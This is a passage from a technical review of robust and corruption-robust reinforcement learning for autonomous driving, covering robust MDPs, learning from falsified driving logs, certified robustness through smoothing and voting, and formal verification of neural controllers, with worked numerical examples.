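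More data also fixes only part of the problem. About 570 recorded passes at full speed give a 95 per cent margin of error of 0.008 around a crash rate of 0.01, just enough to distinguish it from the switching point at 0.018. Further records reduce this margin but not the gap between the dry city and the wet one, so the radius ρ has to stay large enough to cover that gap however long the log becomes.

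### Exact solutions in 2025 and 2026

Recent theory has returned to the more basic question of how fast a computer can solve a robust MDP given the whole uncertainty set. An ordinary MDP is equivalent to a linear program (maximising a linear function under linear constraints), which existing software can solve very efficiently. Extending this formulation directly to robust MDPs produces a non-convex problem. According to Zhong and Ye, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2025) found a convex formulation, but only for an approximation to the original problem.

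Zhong and Ye (October 2026) give an exact linear program for (s,a)-rectangular sets defined by linear constraints. Its solutions recover the robust optimal value and every optimal policy that depends only on the current state. For a fixed discount factor, the program's size grows polynomially with the size of the problem. They also analyse robust policy iteration, which alternates between computing the worst-case value of the current policy and improving its actions. For total-variation, interval and Wasserstein sets, they prove a polynomial bound on the number of arithmetic operations this method needs, and the bound does not depend on how many digits the probabilities have. Other work from 2026 had already proved such bounds for total variation and for sets that limit the change in each probability. These results do not cover KL sets, because their boundaries are curved.

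Zhong and Ye also identify the probable limits of such results. If the discount factor is part of the input instead of fixed, a compact exact linear program that a computer could build quickly would solve parity games in polynomial time, which is a long-standing open problem in computer science. Under s-rectangularity, a problem with rational inputs can have an irrational optimal value, which no linear program with rational coefficients can return.

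These algorithms offer the strongest guarantees in the field because they find the exact optimum. They require a complete description of the nominal model and the set around it. Their running time includes the cube of the number of states multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of actions. For 10,000 states with 5 actions each, the product of these two factors alone is 4 × 10¹⁶ operations.

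### Where driving breaks the assumptions

Traffic states are continuous. Xie and Liu's simple crossing is described by 20 continuous numbers, and dividing each into only ten levels gives 10²⁰ states, which makes a cubic running time impractical. Wang and Zou's algorithms can use neural networks instead of a table with an entry for every state, but the proofs of global optimality cover only the table. Theorists have begun to treat continuous states directly, for instance in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026).

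Almost every guarantee assumes that the designer knows the radius. Wang and colleagues say that the set has to contain the true model for the policy to be reliable in practice, but a designer cannot determine the distance between a simulator and a road by inspecting either one. In the speed example, the right action depends on whether the crash probability can exceed the simulator's by 0.008. A designer who could measure that would know the true crash probability well enough to train on it directly. If the radius is too small, the guarantee does not apply to the road, and if it is too large, the car may never turn. Many developers instead randomise the simulator's physics during training, but they still have to choose the range.

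Simulator access is the easiest assumption to meet during training, since most simulators can start from any chosen state. Real driving cannot be started from an arbitrary state, so methods that rely on such queries cannot be corrected with it. Dong and colleagues also assume, mostly for technical convenience, that every state has some chance of directly following every other, although a car moves only a few metres between decisions.

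Rectangularity is an unrealistic assumption for driving, and more computing power will not fix that. Ice on one bend suggests ice on the next, so a driver who has just slid brakes earlier. In a rectangular robust MDP, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities independently at each state, so the slide gives no information about the road ahead. The optimal policy therefore treats the next bend the same way whether the car has just slid or has spent an hour on dry tarmac.

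## Theory: learning from corrupted driving records

The offline methods described so far assume that every record is accurate, even if it comes from a different city than the one where the car will drive. Corruption-robust methods also allow for false records.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines a contamination model that later papers have largely kept. It starts from a clean data set of N transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An adversary inspects them all and replaces up to εN of them with anything at all. The learner receives the resulting data without knowing which records are false. Here ε is a share of the data, not a sensor error or target accuracy as in earlier sections.

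*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a milder model, which assumes for technical simplicity that the adversary can change rewards and next states but not states or actions. A clock fault that pairs each action with the state from a moment earlier would violate this assumption.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, measure the size of the corruption instead of counting false records. At each step, corruption can change the expected reward plus the value of the next state, and ζ is the sum of the sizes of these changes. If a badly calibrated comfort sensor shifts every reward in a million records by 0.001, the share of false records, ε, is 100 per cent, but ζ is only 1,000, the same as if 1,000 records were each wrong by 1. Ye and colleagues also allow corruption during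 data collection. If a false reading makes the recorded driver brake, everything afterwards changes, but only the false reading counts towards ζ.

### Pessimism and a log of 1,000 merges

Suppose a fleet has logged 1,000 merges onto a motorway. Of these, 980 went well and earned a reward of +1 each, while 20 ended in a collision and earned −50, so the mean reward is −0.02. Waiting for the next gap earns 0.2, so the car should wait. A fault then relabels 10 of the collisions, 1 per cent of the records, as successes. The recorded mean rises to 0.49, and an algorithm that compares the two means will merge. The true mean is still −0.02, so the car loses an average of 0.22 each time it merges instead of waiting.

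Offline algorithms have a general defence against unreliable estimates, called pessimism. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated by chance, and an offline algorithm cannot try the action to correct the error. Pessimistic algorithms therefore subtract from each estimate a penalty that is larger where there are fewer records.

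In the merge example, a reasonable penalty is two standard errors of the mean. For the corrupted log that is 0.32, which lowers the estimate from 0.49 to 0.17, so the car waits instead of merging. If the fleet logs 10,000 merges with the same proportions of crashes and false labels, the penalty drops to 0.10, the lowered estimate is 0.39, and the car merges. More data makes the result worse because the penalty covers only random error, which shrinks as the log grows, while the false labels still shift the mean by 0.51.

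A penalty that allows for corruption must include a part that does not shrink as the log grows. If at most 1 per cent of the merge records are false and every true reward lies between −50 and 1, corruption can have raised the mean by at most 0.01 × 51 = 0.51. Subtracting this from the observed mean gives −0.02, so the car waits however long the log is. The calculation requires knowing that at most 1 per cent of the records are false.

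### Removing outliers removes the crashes

Statisticians often deal with bad data by discarding extreme values. In the clean log of 1,000 merges, the 2 per cent of records furthest from the rest are the 20 collisions. Trimming them leaves 980 successes and a mean of 1, a larger error than the relabelling caused. Trimming 1 per cent from each end is little better. It removes ten collisions and ten successes, which gives a mean of 0.48, so the car merges even though the log contained no errors. Using the median instead of the mean also gives 1.

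Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, analyse a more careful version of trimming. They study online learning with corrupted rewards, but the estimation problem is the same. Their algorithm splits the rewards recorded for each state and action in two, uses one half to find cut-off values, and averages the rewards in the other half that lie between them. With M records, the error is at most

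Cσ(√ε + √(log(8/δ)/M))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, δ is the permitted probability of failure and C is a constant of at least 1. The second term vanishes as data accumulate and the first does not. For the clean merges σ is 7.1, so at ε = 0.01 the bound allows an error of at least 0.71, more than three times the difference between merging and waiting.

A better estimator would not help much, because Maity and Mitra prove that an error of order σ√ε is unavoidable when the learner knows only an upper bound on the variance of the rewards. They point out that true values from the tail of a distribution are hard to tell from an adversary's outliers. Rare crashes with large penalties form such a tail, and they also make σ large.

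Trimming helps when false rewards can be arbitrarily large, since one logged reward of a million would ruin a plain mean. In driving, the designer sets the rewards and knows their range, so a range check would reject that record. Within that range, 1 per cent corruption can move the plain mean by at most 0.51, so the plain mean has a better guarantee here than the trimmed mean.

If each state and action always earned the same reward, the median would recover it exactly as long as most records were true, as Maity and Mitra note. Describing the merges in more detail could bring the data closer to this case. Suppose all 20 collisions happened in the 20 shortest gaps. Recording gap length would then reveal that merging into such a gap always ends in a crash. But the same ten false labels would make up half of the records for those gaps, so the median could no longer identify the true reward.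 More detail separates dangerous situations from safe ones, but it also lets an adversary concentrate false labels on the dangerous ones.

### Robust least-squares value iteration

Zhang and colleagues use this concentration to prove a lower bound that applies to every algorithm. Suppose a table has 10,000 states with 5 actions each, or 50,000 state-action pairs. However the fleet collects its data, the rarest pair makes up at most 1/50,000 of the records. An adversary who can falsify one record in 100,000 can target only that pair and shift its mean reward by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The learner then cannot distinguish a good action from one that looks good because its records are false.

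The general result is for linear MDPs, in which the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features of the state and action. A table is the special case with one feature per state-action pair. No algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than order dHε over H decisions, even with unlimited data and an adversary who changes only rewards. Once d reaches 1/ε, no algorithm can give a useful guarantee. For the table above, this happens when one record in 50,000 is false.

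The paper's own algorithm is robust least-squares value iteration. It works backwards from the last decision:

1. Take a separate random part of the data for each of the H decisions.
2. For each record, add the observed reward to the estimated value of the next state.
3. Fit these sums as a linear function of the features, with a regression method that tolerates a share ε of false records.
4. Subtract a pessimism penalty and clip the result to the range of possible values.
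5. Choose the action with the highest remaining value, and move to the previous decision.

The theorems assume such a robust regression method and rely on the statistics literature to supply it.

The first guarantee needs full coverage, which the paper expresses by a number ξ. For a table, ξ is the share of clean records that belong to the rarest state-action pair. No pessimism penalty is necessary in this case, and the algorithm does not need to know ε if the regression method does not. Its loss compared with the best policy has one part that shrinks as 1/√N and another of order

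(σ + H)H²ε/ξ

that never shrinks. Consider ten seconds of driving with 40 decisions, and set the reward noise σ to zero and the unstated constant to 1. The second part is then 64,000 ε/ξ, while the most that a policy can lose is 40. The guarantee therefore has content only if ε is below ξ/1,600. For the table of 50,000 pairs, with all pairs equally common, that is one false record in 80 million. The lower bound rules out any guarantee at about one in 50,000, so the rate that the best possible algorithm could tolerate lies somewhere between these two figures.

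The second guarantee requires the data to cover only one comparison policy, whereas full coverage would require records of every action in every situation, including accelerating into a stationary lorry. A number κ measures how well the data cover the comparison policy. In the tabular case, κ is the largest ratio between how often that policy uses a state-action pair and how often the pair appears in the data. With enough data, the algorithm does nearly as well as any policy with a moderate κ, so it can nearly match the best behaviour that the logs cover.

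This weaker requirement has two drawbacks. The lasting loss now grows with √ε instead of ε, so dividing the number of false records by 100 divides the loss by only 10. The algorithm also needs a pessimism penalty that allows for false records and depends on ε. In the tabular case, the part of this penalty that accounts for corruption is of order H√(ε/ν), where ν is the state-action pair's share of the data. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty is larger than necessary when coverage is good but stays bounded when coverage becomes poor, whereas an earlier penalty from online learning grows without bound.

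### Why the corruption level has to be known

Zhang and colleagues prove that without full coverage, an algorithm generally cannot work out from the data how much of it is false.

The proof uses two actions, which can be read as merging early and waiting, with rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose 1 per cent of the records show early merges, all successful, and the other 99 per cent show waiting, with a mean reward of 0.5. Two worlds could produce this log. In the first, the records are true and early merging always works. In the second, early merging always fails, but an adversary has rewritten every record of it, which takes a corruption level of 1 per cent. An algorithm that finds the best policy from every sufficiently long clean log must merge early in the first world. Because the log is the same in the second world, the algorithm also merges early there and earns 0 instead of the average 0.5 from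 waiting.

Good coverage of the best action does not help. In the second world, 99 per cent of the records show the best action, which is to wait. The theorem extends the argument to any ε up to one half. For each such ε and each algorithm that succeeds on clean data, there is a problem in which the adversary causes a loss of at least 0.5 with probability at least 1/4.

An online learner can overcome corrupted records because it can try a manoeuvre, such as early merging, and observe the result. Zhang and colleagues cite an online method that handles an unknown level of corruption, provided it has a policy that explores widely enough. A car would have to try doubtful manoeuvres on the road or in a simulator, and the simulator reintroduces model mismatch.

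A known upper limit on ε is sufficient, but a loose one reduces the car's expected reward. In the log with 990 apparent successes and 10 collisions, a designer who allows for 1 per cent corruption makes the car wait. If the log was accurate, merging was worth 0.49, and the car gives up 0.29 each time it waits. If the log was corrupted, merging would have earned 0.22 less than waiting. The designer needs information from outside the log to decide which error to risk.

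### Weighting records by uncertainty

Ye and colleagues extended the theory beyond linear models and reduced the loss from corruption. Ordinary regression minimises the sum of squared errors, so a false record in a thinly covered region can bend the fitted function a long way. Their method divides each squared error by a factor

σᵢ² = max(1, uᵢ/α)

where uᵢ is the uncertainty of record i and α is a tuning constant. The uncertainty measures how far two candidate functions can disagree about this record relative to their disagreement over the whole data set. In a linear model, 1/uᵢ² is roughly the number of records that carry the same information. A record with many others like it keeps its full weight, and an isolated one counts for less.

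The uncertainties depend on the weights, so the algorithm starts with equal weights, recomputes them in rounds and stops when no σᵢ² more than doubles in a round. Ye and colleagues prove that this process ends and that the approximate weights are good enough. The rest of the algorithm resembles the method of Zhang and colleagues, with a backward pass, a weighted regression at each decision and a pessimism penalty.

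For n recorded drives, the loss is of order

H√(ln 𝒩/(nC)) + ζ/(nC)

up to logarithmic factors. Here 𝒩 measures the size of the function class, and C, which is at most 1, measures how well the data distinguish the functions in it. The first term is what the algorithm would lose on clean data, and corruption simply adds the second. In the merge example, ten records that are each wrong by 51 give ζ = 510, and ζ/n = 0.51 is how far the mean moved. With a million drives, a total corruption of about 1,000 leaves the loss at the same order as with clean data. Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound for linear MDPs, which shows that no algorithm can improve the order of the second term.

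This linear dependence on corruption is better than the square root that Zhang and colleagues obtained without full coverage, but the comparison is not quite fair because the simpler bound above assumes that the data explore the whole function class well, which for a linear model amounts to full coverage. The paper describes its condition as coverage of a single good policy, and one version of the theorem does use such a coefficient.

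Uncertainty weighting avoids the main fault of trimming because the weights depend on the situation and the action, not on the outcome, so a crash during a common manoeuvre keeps its weight. However, the weights cannot correct the merge log. All 1,000 records describe the same situation and action, so they get equal weights and the mean stays at 0.49. Any protection has to come from the penalty, whose size in the theory depends on a known ζ. In their experiments on simulated robots, Ye and colleagues instead tuned α by hand, and later practical algorithms such as Robust IQL also depend on tuning. Another line of work trains many policies on separate parts of the data and has them vote, which can yield certificates for a particular policy.

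### More features than records

Modern driving systems describe a scene with thousands of numbers, often more than the number of drives a developer has recorded. The earlier bounds are useless in that case because they grow with d, the number of features. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) assumes that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, where s is small and nobody knows which features they are. The adversary may corrupt a share ε of whole trajectories.

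With full coverage, value iteration still works, and its lasting loss is of order H³s√ε/ξ, which no longer contains d. If the data cover only one good policy, the analysis fails even on clean data. Value iteration picks its actions after computing the estimates, so it tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high, and the standard proof therefore needs a separate penalty for every situation and action. Since the relevant features are unknown, each penalty must cover the worst set of 2s features in that situation. Tran and colleagues show that these separate worst cases add up to a penalty far larger than the error it should cover, and that the excess grows with the amount of data.

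Their solution is an actor-critic method. For a fixed policy, the critic searches for the lowest value at the start of the drive that is consistent with the data, and the actor then adjusts the policy slightly in response. The method applies pessimism only to this starting value instead of to every situation. The lasting loss is of order H³√(κsε), the first bound of this kind to remain meaningful when there are more features than records.

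Nobody can yet run this method on a large problem, because its regression step must search through combinations of features, which is NP-hard. Replacing that step with a fast regression method worsens the dependence on corruption to ε^(1/4), so cutting false records a hundredfold reduces the loss by a factor of only about 3. Even then, the critic's optimisation has no known polynomial-time solution without further assumptions about the data. It is also unclear why only a few features in a neural network's description of traffic should matter.

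*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, March 2026) extends the theory to multiple agents. Instead of rewards, each record in the data contains two trajectories and each agent's preference between them. The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The loss is the sum of what each agent could still gain by such a change.

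Here too, the loss grows almost linearly with ε under full coverage and with √ε under weaker coverage. The weaker condition requires data on an equilibrium and on every departure from it by a single agent. If the equilibrium is a junction where everyone gives way correctly, the data must also include cases where one driver fails to give way. Both algorithms are computationally intractable. Nika and colleagues obtain a faster, quasi-polynomial-time algorithm by accepting a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this looser solution, a shared random signal coordinates the agents, and no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it.

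| Result | What the adversary corrupts | Coverage | Growth of lasting loss | Effect of 100 times less corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Share of transitions | Full | ε | ÷ 100 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Share of transitions | One good policy | √ε | ÷ 10 |
| Ye and colleagues | Total amount over n drives | Well-explored function class | ζ/n | ÷ 100 |
| Tran and colleagues | Share of trajectories | Full | √ε | ÷ 10 |
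| Tran and colleagues, slow regression | Share of trajectories | One good policy | √ε | ÷ 10 |
| Tran and colleagues, fast regression | Share of trajectories | One good policy | ε^(1/4) | ÷ 3.2 |
| Nika and colleagues | Share of preference records | Full | Almost ε | Almost ÷ 100 |
| Nika and colleagues | Share of preference records | Equilibrium and single departures | √ε | ÷ 10 |

### What a fleet's logs would have to satisfy

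A fleet operator could estimate ε by checking a random sample of records against an independent source such as video. If 3,000 records contain no errors, the operator can be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that ε is below 0.1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that ε is below the one in 80 million from the earlier example, the operator would have to check 240 million records and find no errors. Random audits are also poor at finding corruption concentrated in rare events. Comparing every logged merge with repair bills and police reports would probably improve safety more than a random check of the same number of records.

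Corrupted records are easier to handle when the learner knows which vehicle sent each one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a share α of the data sources can report anything and the rest are honest. Their estimator computes a mean and a confidence interval for each source, finds the largest group of sources whose intervals all overlap at some point, and averages that group. With m sources that each send n records, the error is of order (σ/√n)(1/√m + α√(log m)), so it goes to zero as each vehicle sends more records. No estimator can achieve this when the adversary can falsify records anywhere in a pooled log. However, the method needs an honest majority, which a software fault could eliminate because it usually affects every car that runs the same version. The method also assumes that all honest vehicles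 sample the same distribution, so a car that drives on unusually dangerous streets could look faulty.

Coverage is harder to establish, because the theorems refer to the data before corruption and the operator has only the data after it. If 0.1 per cent of a log shows emergency swerves and up to 0.1 per cent of the log may be false, the operator cannot be sure that it contains a single real swerve. Dangerous situations are rare in a normal fleet's records, so small amounts of corruption do the most damage there. Requiring the data to cover only one good policy is more realistic, since careful drivers do produce such data, but it gives no assurance that the car will learn what to do once it is in danger.

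The assumed function class may be the most demanding condition. Zhang and colleagues need features in which traffic is exactly linear. Ye and colleagues allow neural networks, but the class has to contain the optimal value function and the result of applying the Bellman equation to any function with values between 0 and 1. Their definition of corruption can include violations of this condition, but these weaken the bound. Suppose the best available network misses the right-hand side of the Bellman equation by 0.01 at each of 40 decisions, with the total reward of a drive scaled to at most 1. Then ζ is 0.4 per drive even if every record is accurate, and the bound on the loss stays at or above 0.4 however many drives the fleet adds.

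## Certificates: guarantees computed for a particular policy

The theorems so far describe what a learning algorithm achieves on any problem that meets their conditions, which a fleet operator can rarely check. A certificate applies to one trained policy. After a developer trains the policy by any method, a program computes a limit on how far a bounded disturbance can change its actions or its return. For a given situation, a certificate covers every alteration of the sensor readings up to a stated size, whereas tests cover only the alterations tried. A car that brakes correctly in 1,000 trials with altered readings may still accelerate under another alteration that an attacker finds.

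### Smoothing the action values

Many policies estimate a value for each available action and take the action with the highest value. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies such policies with randomised smoothing, a technique from image classification. Before each decision, the program makes many copies of the observation, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and averages each action's estimated values across the copies. The car takes the action with the highest average.

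Averaging over noise prevents the values from changing abruptly. Rescale them so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1, and let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the observation moves by a Euclidean distance d, then Φ⁻¹(q) changes by at most d/σ for any action. In the worst case the best action loses d/σ and its rival gains as much, so the two cannot change places until 2d/σ equals the gap between them. Solving for d gives the certified radius:

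r = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

With averages of 0.8 and 0.6 and σ = 0.1, the radius is 0.05 × (0.842 − 0.253), or about 0.029. This limits the combined change to the whole observation. If an attacker changes each of 26 numbers equally, the certificate covers a change of only 0.029/√26, or about 0.006, in each. That is 0.6 m on the earlier scale, where 100 m becomes 1. If the attacker changes only one distance, the certificate covers 2.9 m, still far less than the 14 m error in the left-turn example. Covering 14 m with the same two averages would take σ = 0.48, which adds noise of 48 m to every distance. A car that averages over that much noise could hardly distinguish a safe gap from a short one, so the two averages would move closer together and the radius would shrink again.

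The program can only estimate the averages from samples. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies and a 95 per cent confidence level, which gives a margin of error of 0.012 on each average and reduces the radius in the example to 0.026. With 100 copies, the margin would be 0.12 and the example would get no certificate. On video games, 10,000 evaluations took between 2 and 9 seconds, which is too slow for a car that chooses an action four times a second, though a small network with 26 inputs would run much faster. The car can't skip the sampling, because the guarantee applies to the smoothed policy and not to the original network.

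The confidence level also applies to one decision at a time. Over 30 independent decisions, the confidence that every certificate holds can fall to 0.95³⁰, or 21 per cent. Requiring 99.83 per cent confidence at each decision restores 95 per cent for the whole drive and lowers the example's radius only from 0.026 to 0.024.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to policies from nine training methods, including adversarial training, in four environments. One was highway-env, where the observation has 25 numbers, the policy chooses among five actions (change lane left or right, speed up, slow down, do nothing) and a drive lasts at most 30 decisions. No method was best throughout. CARRL, which picks the action with the highest guaranteed value, did best when the smoothing noise was small. RadialRL, which trains on a worst-case loss, had the best guaranteed returns when the noise was large. For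 one version of SA-MDP, which penalises changes of action during training, the choices stayed stable over a wide range of noise levels.

Results differed greatly between games. In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, the two SA-MDP versions reached radii above 2.0 with σ = 4, and RadialRL reached 1.6 with σ = 1. In Pong, most methods needed σ between 0.01 and 0.03. A radius of 2.0 is far larger than 0.029, but spread evenly over the 100,800 colour values in a full Freeway frame, it is again about 0.006 per value.

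### From one decision to a whole drive

A certificate for the return has to deal with disturbances at every step. The simplest bound from Wu and colleagues adds noise to whole drives, averages the returns and subtracts an allowance for the attack. For H decisions with a disturbance of up to ε each, the allowance is

0.80 × (ε√H/σ) × (highest possible return − lowest possible return)

With ε = 0.03, σ = 0.1 and H = 30, it is 1.3 times the entire range of returns, so the bound is useless. Wu and colleagues call it too loose for practical use.

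Their second bound is on the median return under attack. With the same numbers, that median is at least the 5th percentile of the returns in runs with random noise alone, which is easy to estimate from 10,000 simulated runs. For a drive of 300 decisions, however, the bound would depend on roughly the worst run in ten million, and 10,000 runs are too few to estimate that. The bound also fails against an attacker who adapts to the noise during the drive. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives a bound on expected total reward that holds against such attackers, but it sets one disturbance budget for the entire drive.

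The third method from Wu and colleagues searches directly for the worst outcome. At each decision, the certified radii show which actions an attacker with budget ε could cause. The program follows each of these actions to the next state and repeats the process until it has a tree of every drive the attacker could cause. The lowest return in the tree is the guarantee. On the highway, this guarantee was the tightest of the three. The search assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is false in traffic, and it covers only one starting state. The tree can also grow exponentially. With five possible actions at each decision, there are about 10 million drives after 10 decisions and about 10²¹ after 30. Wu and colleagues limited the highway search to 10 decisions.

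In highway driving with large σ, policies trained with RadialRL and CARRL earned noticeably more reward under simulated attack than their certificates guaranteed. Either the attack was weak or the certificates were too pessimistic, and the experiment doesn't show which.

Recent work aims to improve certificates through training. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) makes the certified radius something the training algorithm can increase step by step. Its approximate radius for keeping the return above a threshold is proportional to σ and to how far the average return exceeds that threshold. If returns range from 0 to 30, the average is 28, the threshold is 20 and σ is 0.1, the radius is 0.033 for the whole drive, or 0.006 per decision over 30 decisions. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) considers risk-sensitive objectives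 instead of average returns.

### Voting against poisoned records

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) certifies policies against false training data. It splits the recorded trajectories into u parts, trains a separate policy on each part and has the policies vote on every action. A fixed formula assigns each trajectory to a part based on its own contents, so adding a false trajectory does not move the others.

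Suppose there are 50 parts, and 31 policies vote to brake, 12 to keep speed and 7 for other actions. A false trajectory enters one part and can change at most one vote. Turning a vote for braking into one for keeping speed cuts the lead of 19 by two. After nine such changes, braking still wins by 22 to 21, and a tenth reverses the result. In general, the action withstands a poisoning size of

K = (n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down

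where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the top two actions. If the lead is even, a tie can lower K by one. An added or removed trajectory counts as 1 towards the poisoning size. A replaced one counts as 2, because the false version may land in a different part from the original. The example therefore withstands nine false additions, but only four replacements.

The table gives results for 50 parts and policies trained with DQN, a standard Q-learning method for neural networks. Breakout is an Atari game in which a paddle returns a ball. "Pooled" means that the policies' votes from the last four decisions count together. Rewards are averages over 20 runs without poisoning, and each poisoning size is an average over all decisions.

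| Environment | Reward, one policy trained on all data | Reward, vote at each step | Reward, pooled votes | Poisoning size, vote at each step | Poisoning size, pooled votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 28.90 | 29.05 | 13.43 | 7.16 | 6.27 |
| Freeway | 12.00 | 10.95 | 11.65 | 16.78 | 17.16 |
| Breakout | 97.60 | 60.25 | 14.95 | 2.07 | 1.92 |

On the highway, voting at each step did not reduce clean performance, and the average decision withstood about seven added trajectories or three replaced ones. The loss on Breakout is uncertain because rewards varied widely between runs. Pooling is meant to stabilise close votes by including votes from earlier steps, which helps in Freeway, where the right action is nearly always to walk forward. The highway policy changed its action at more than half the steps, so earlier votes were poor evidence for the current action, and pooling halved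 the reward.

These certificates protect against changes to only a small fraction of a large data set. Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies withstands at most 25 false trajectories, however large the log is. For Freeway, with 121,892 trajectories, that was 0.02 per cent of the data at best. Protecting a fleet's log of a million drives against 10,000 false additions would require at least 20,000 policies, each trained on about 50 drives. The guarantee does not cover a software fault that affects every record.

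Splitting the data also makes rare dangers harder to learn. If a log contains 20 emergency swerves, at most 20 of the 50 policies are trained on any. The other 30 or more can outvote them, so the swerves may drop out of the majority's decision just as crashes drop out of a trimmed mean. Highway-env is a poor test of this problem, since policies trained on a fiftieth of its data did about as well as one trained on all of it.

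Wu and colleagues also bound the total reward under poisoning with a tree search like the one for altered observations, again assuming a deterministic environment. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) continues this work with ideas from differential privacy, techniques that limit how much any single record can affect what an algorithm learns.

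### Verifying the network

The certificates for single decisions guarantee only that the action stays the same. Formal verification can check whether it is the right action, if someone can define "right" precisely. For example, a developer might require the policy to brake whenever the car ahead is within 10 m and getting closer. If the network brakes for every such observation, a verifier can then prove it. If it doesn't, an exact verifier will find an observation for which the network fails to brake.

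*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) describes a common method that passes ranges instead of single numbers through the network, one layer at a time. In an invented example, a network has one input x and a braking score of max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5), which must exceed 0.35 for every x between 0.6 and 0.8. The first term lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3, so the calculated range for the score is 0.3 to 0.7, and the proof fails. The true score is 0.5 for every x in this range, but the calculation ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same x. Splitting the range at 0.7 and treating each half separately raises the lower limit to 0.4, and the proof succeeds.

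Exact verifiers repeat such splits until they can decide. The problem is NP-complete, and the number of cases can double with every unit in the network. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) tried leading verifiers on control tasks that included following another car, and none verified any network within half an hour.

Sensor data make verification harder. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained a dozen networks with reinforcement learning to steer a small racing car from laser distance readings. The best verifiers of the time could handle about 40 laser rays, while a typical scan has 1,081. In experiments with a real car, the proofs were a good guide to safe behaviour where the surroundings resembled the model.

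Checking one decision at a time is also not enough, because each action changes what the car observes next. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) concludes that verification must account for this interaction as well as the network's response to single inputs. One solution is to find a safety condition that holds now and that every permitted action preserves. Suppose two cars are driving at 20 m/s. The front car can brake at 8 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 5 m/s² after a one-second delay. The rear car needs 60 m to stop and the front car needs 25 m, so the gap must be at least 35 m. If the rear car only takes actions that keep the gap at or above the distance required at the current speeds, it can never hit the car in front.

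Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, prove a guarantee of this kind with a theorem prover. Their model allows reaction times and braking forces to vary, but has a single lane with cars only ahead or behind. The model can be used to verify a neural controller or to build a monitor that overrides unsafe actions while the car drives. Through the proof, they also found that the simulator, highway-env, did not match the written specification of their case study. After they tried to repair the mismatch, they still found numerous counterexamples that pointed to faults in the training environment.

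Other recent methods make the policy easier to verify. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) runs an approximate verifier in every training iteration, so training favours networks for which a proof is likely to succeed. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) keeps its networks small because larger networks make the computed limits less precise. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* uses sampling to map where a policy is unsafe, then builds a filter that corrects its actions there. The last two concern robot navigation, where speeds are lower than on a road.

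### Stable actions and safe driving

An unsafe policy can have a perfect stability certificate. A policy that always accelerates would have one, since no disturbance to its observations can change its action. Certificates based on voting have the same weakness. If all 50 policies were trained only on dry roads, they may vote unanimously to keep speed on ice, and the certificate would show the highest possible resistance to poisoning.

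A small radius does not always mean danger, because the radius can also be small when the choice of action hardly matters. In Pong, Wu and colleagues found that the radius was large when the ball approached the policy's paddle and small when no ball was in play. With no ball, all actions have about the same value, so a small perturbation can change the policy's choice. On the road, the radius would also be small for a choice between two equally empty lanes. A developer who trained only for larger radii could waste effort on such choices.

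Averages over a drive hide the decisions that matter most. If 29 decisions withstand 12 false trajectories each and the last withstands none, the average is 11.6, but a single false trajectory can change the last decision. If that decision is whether to pull out in front of a lorry, the other 29 certificates do not prevent a crash. Even if every decision has a certificate, the drive is safe only if traffic behaves as it did during the calculation. When another driver brakes unexpectedly, the car enters states for which nobody has computed a radius.

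When a car vanishes from the observation, like the one behind the parked lorry earlier, the change is far larger than these radii. In highway-env, each vehicle's entry includes a presence indicator, and changing it from 1 to 0 moves the observation by a distance of 1, 34 times the radius of 0.029. Fog or a misaligned sensor can shift many readings in the same direction for minutes. Verification can cover such faults if a developer describes them as a region of possible inputs. The patterns of laser faults that Ivanov and colleagues identified on their car could be a starting point.

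## Simulation experiments: altered observations and adversarial training

The certificates described so far cover small disturbances, often less than a metre of error in a measured distance. Researchers mostly rely on adversarial training to handle larger ones. They train the policy in a simulator while an adversary alters its observations, then count how often the trained policy crashes under attack, although a poor policy can appear robust if the adversary is weak.

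### The state-adversarial MDP

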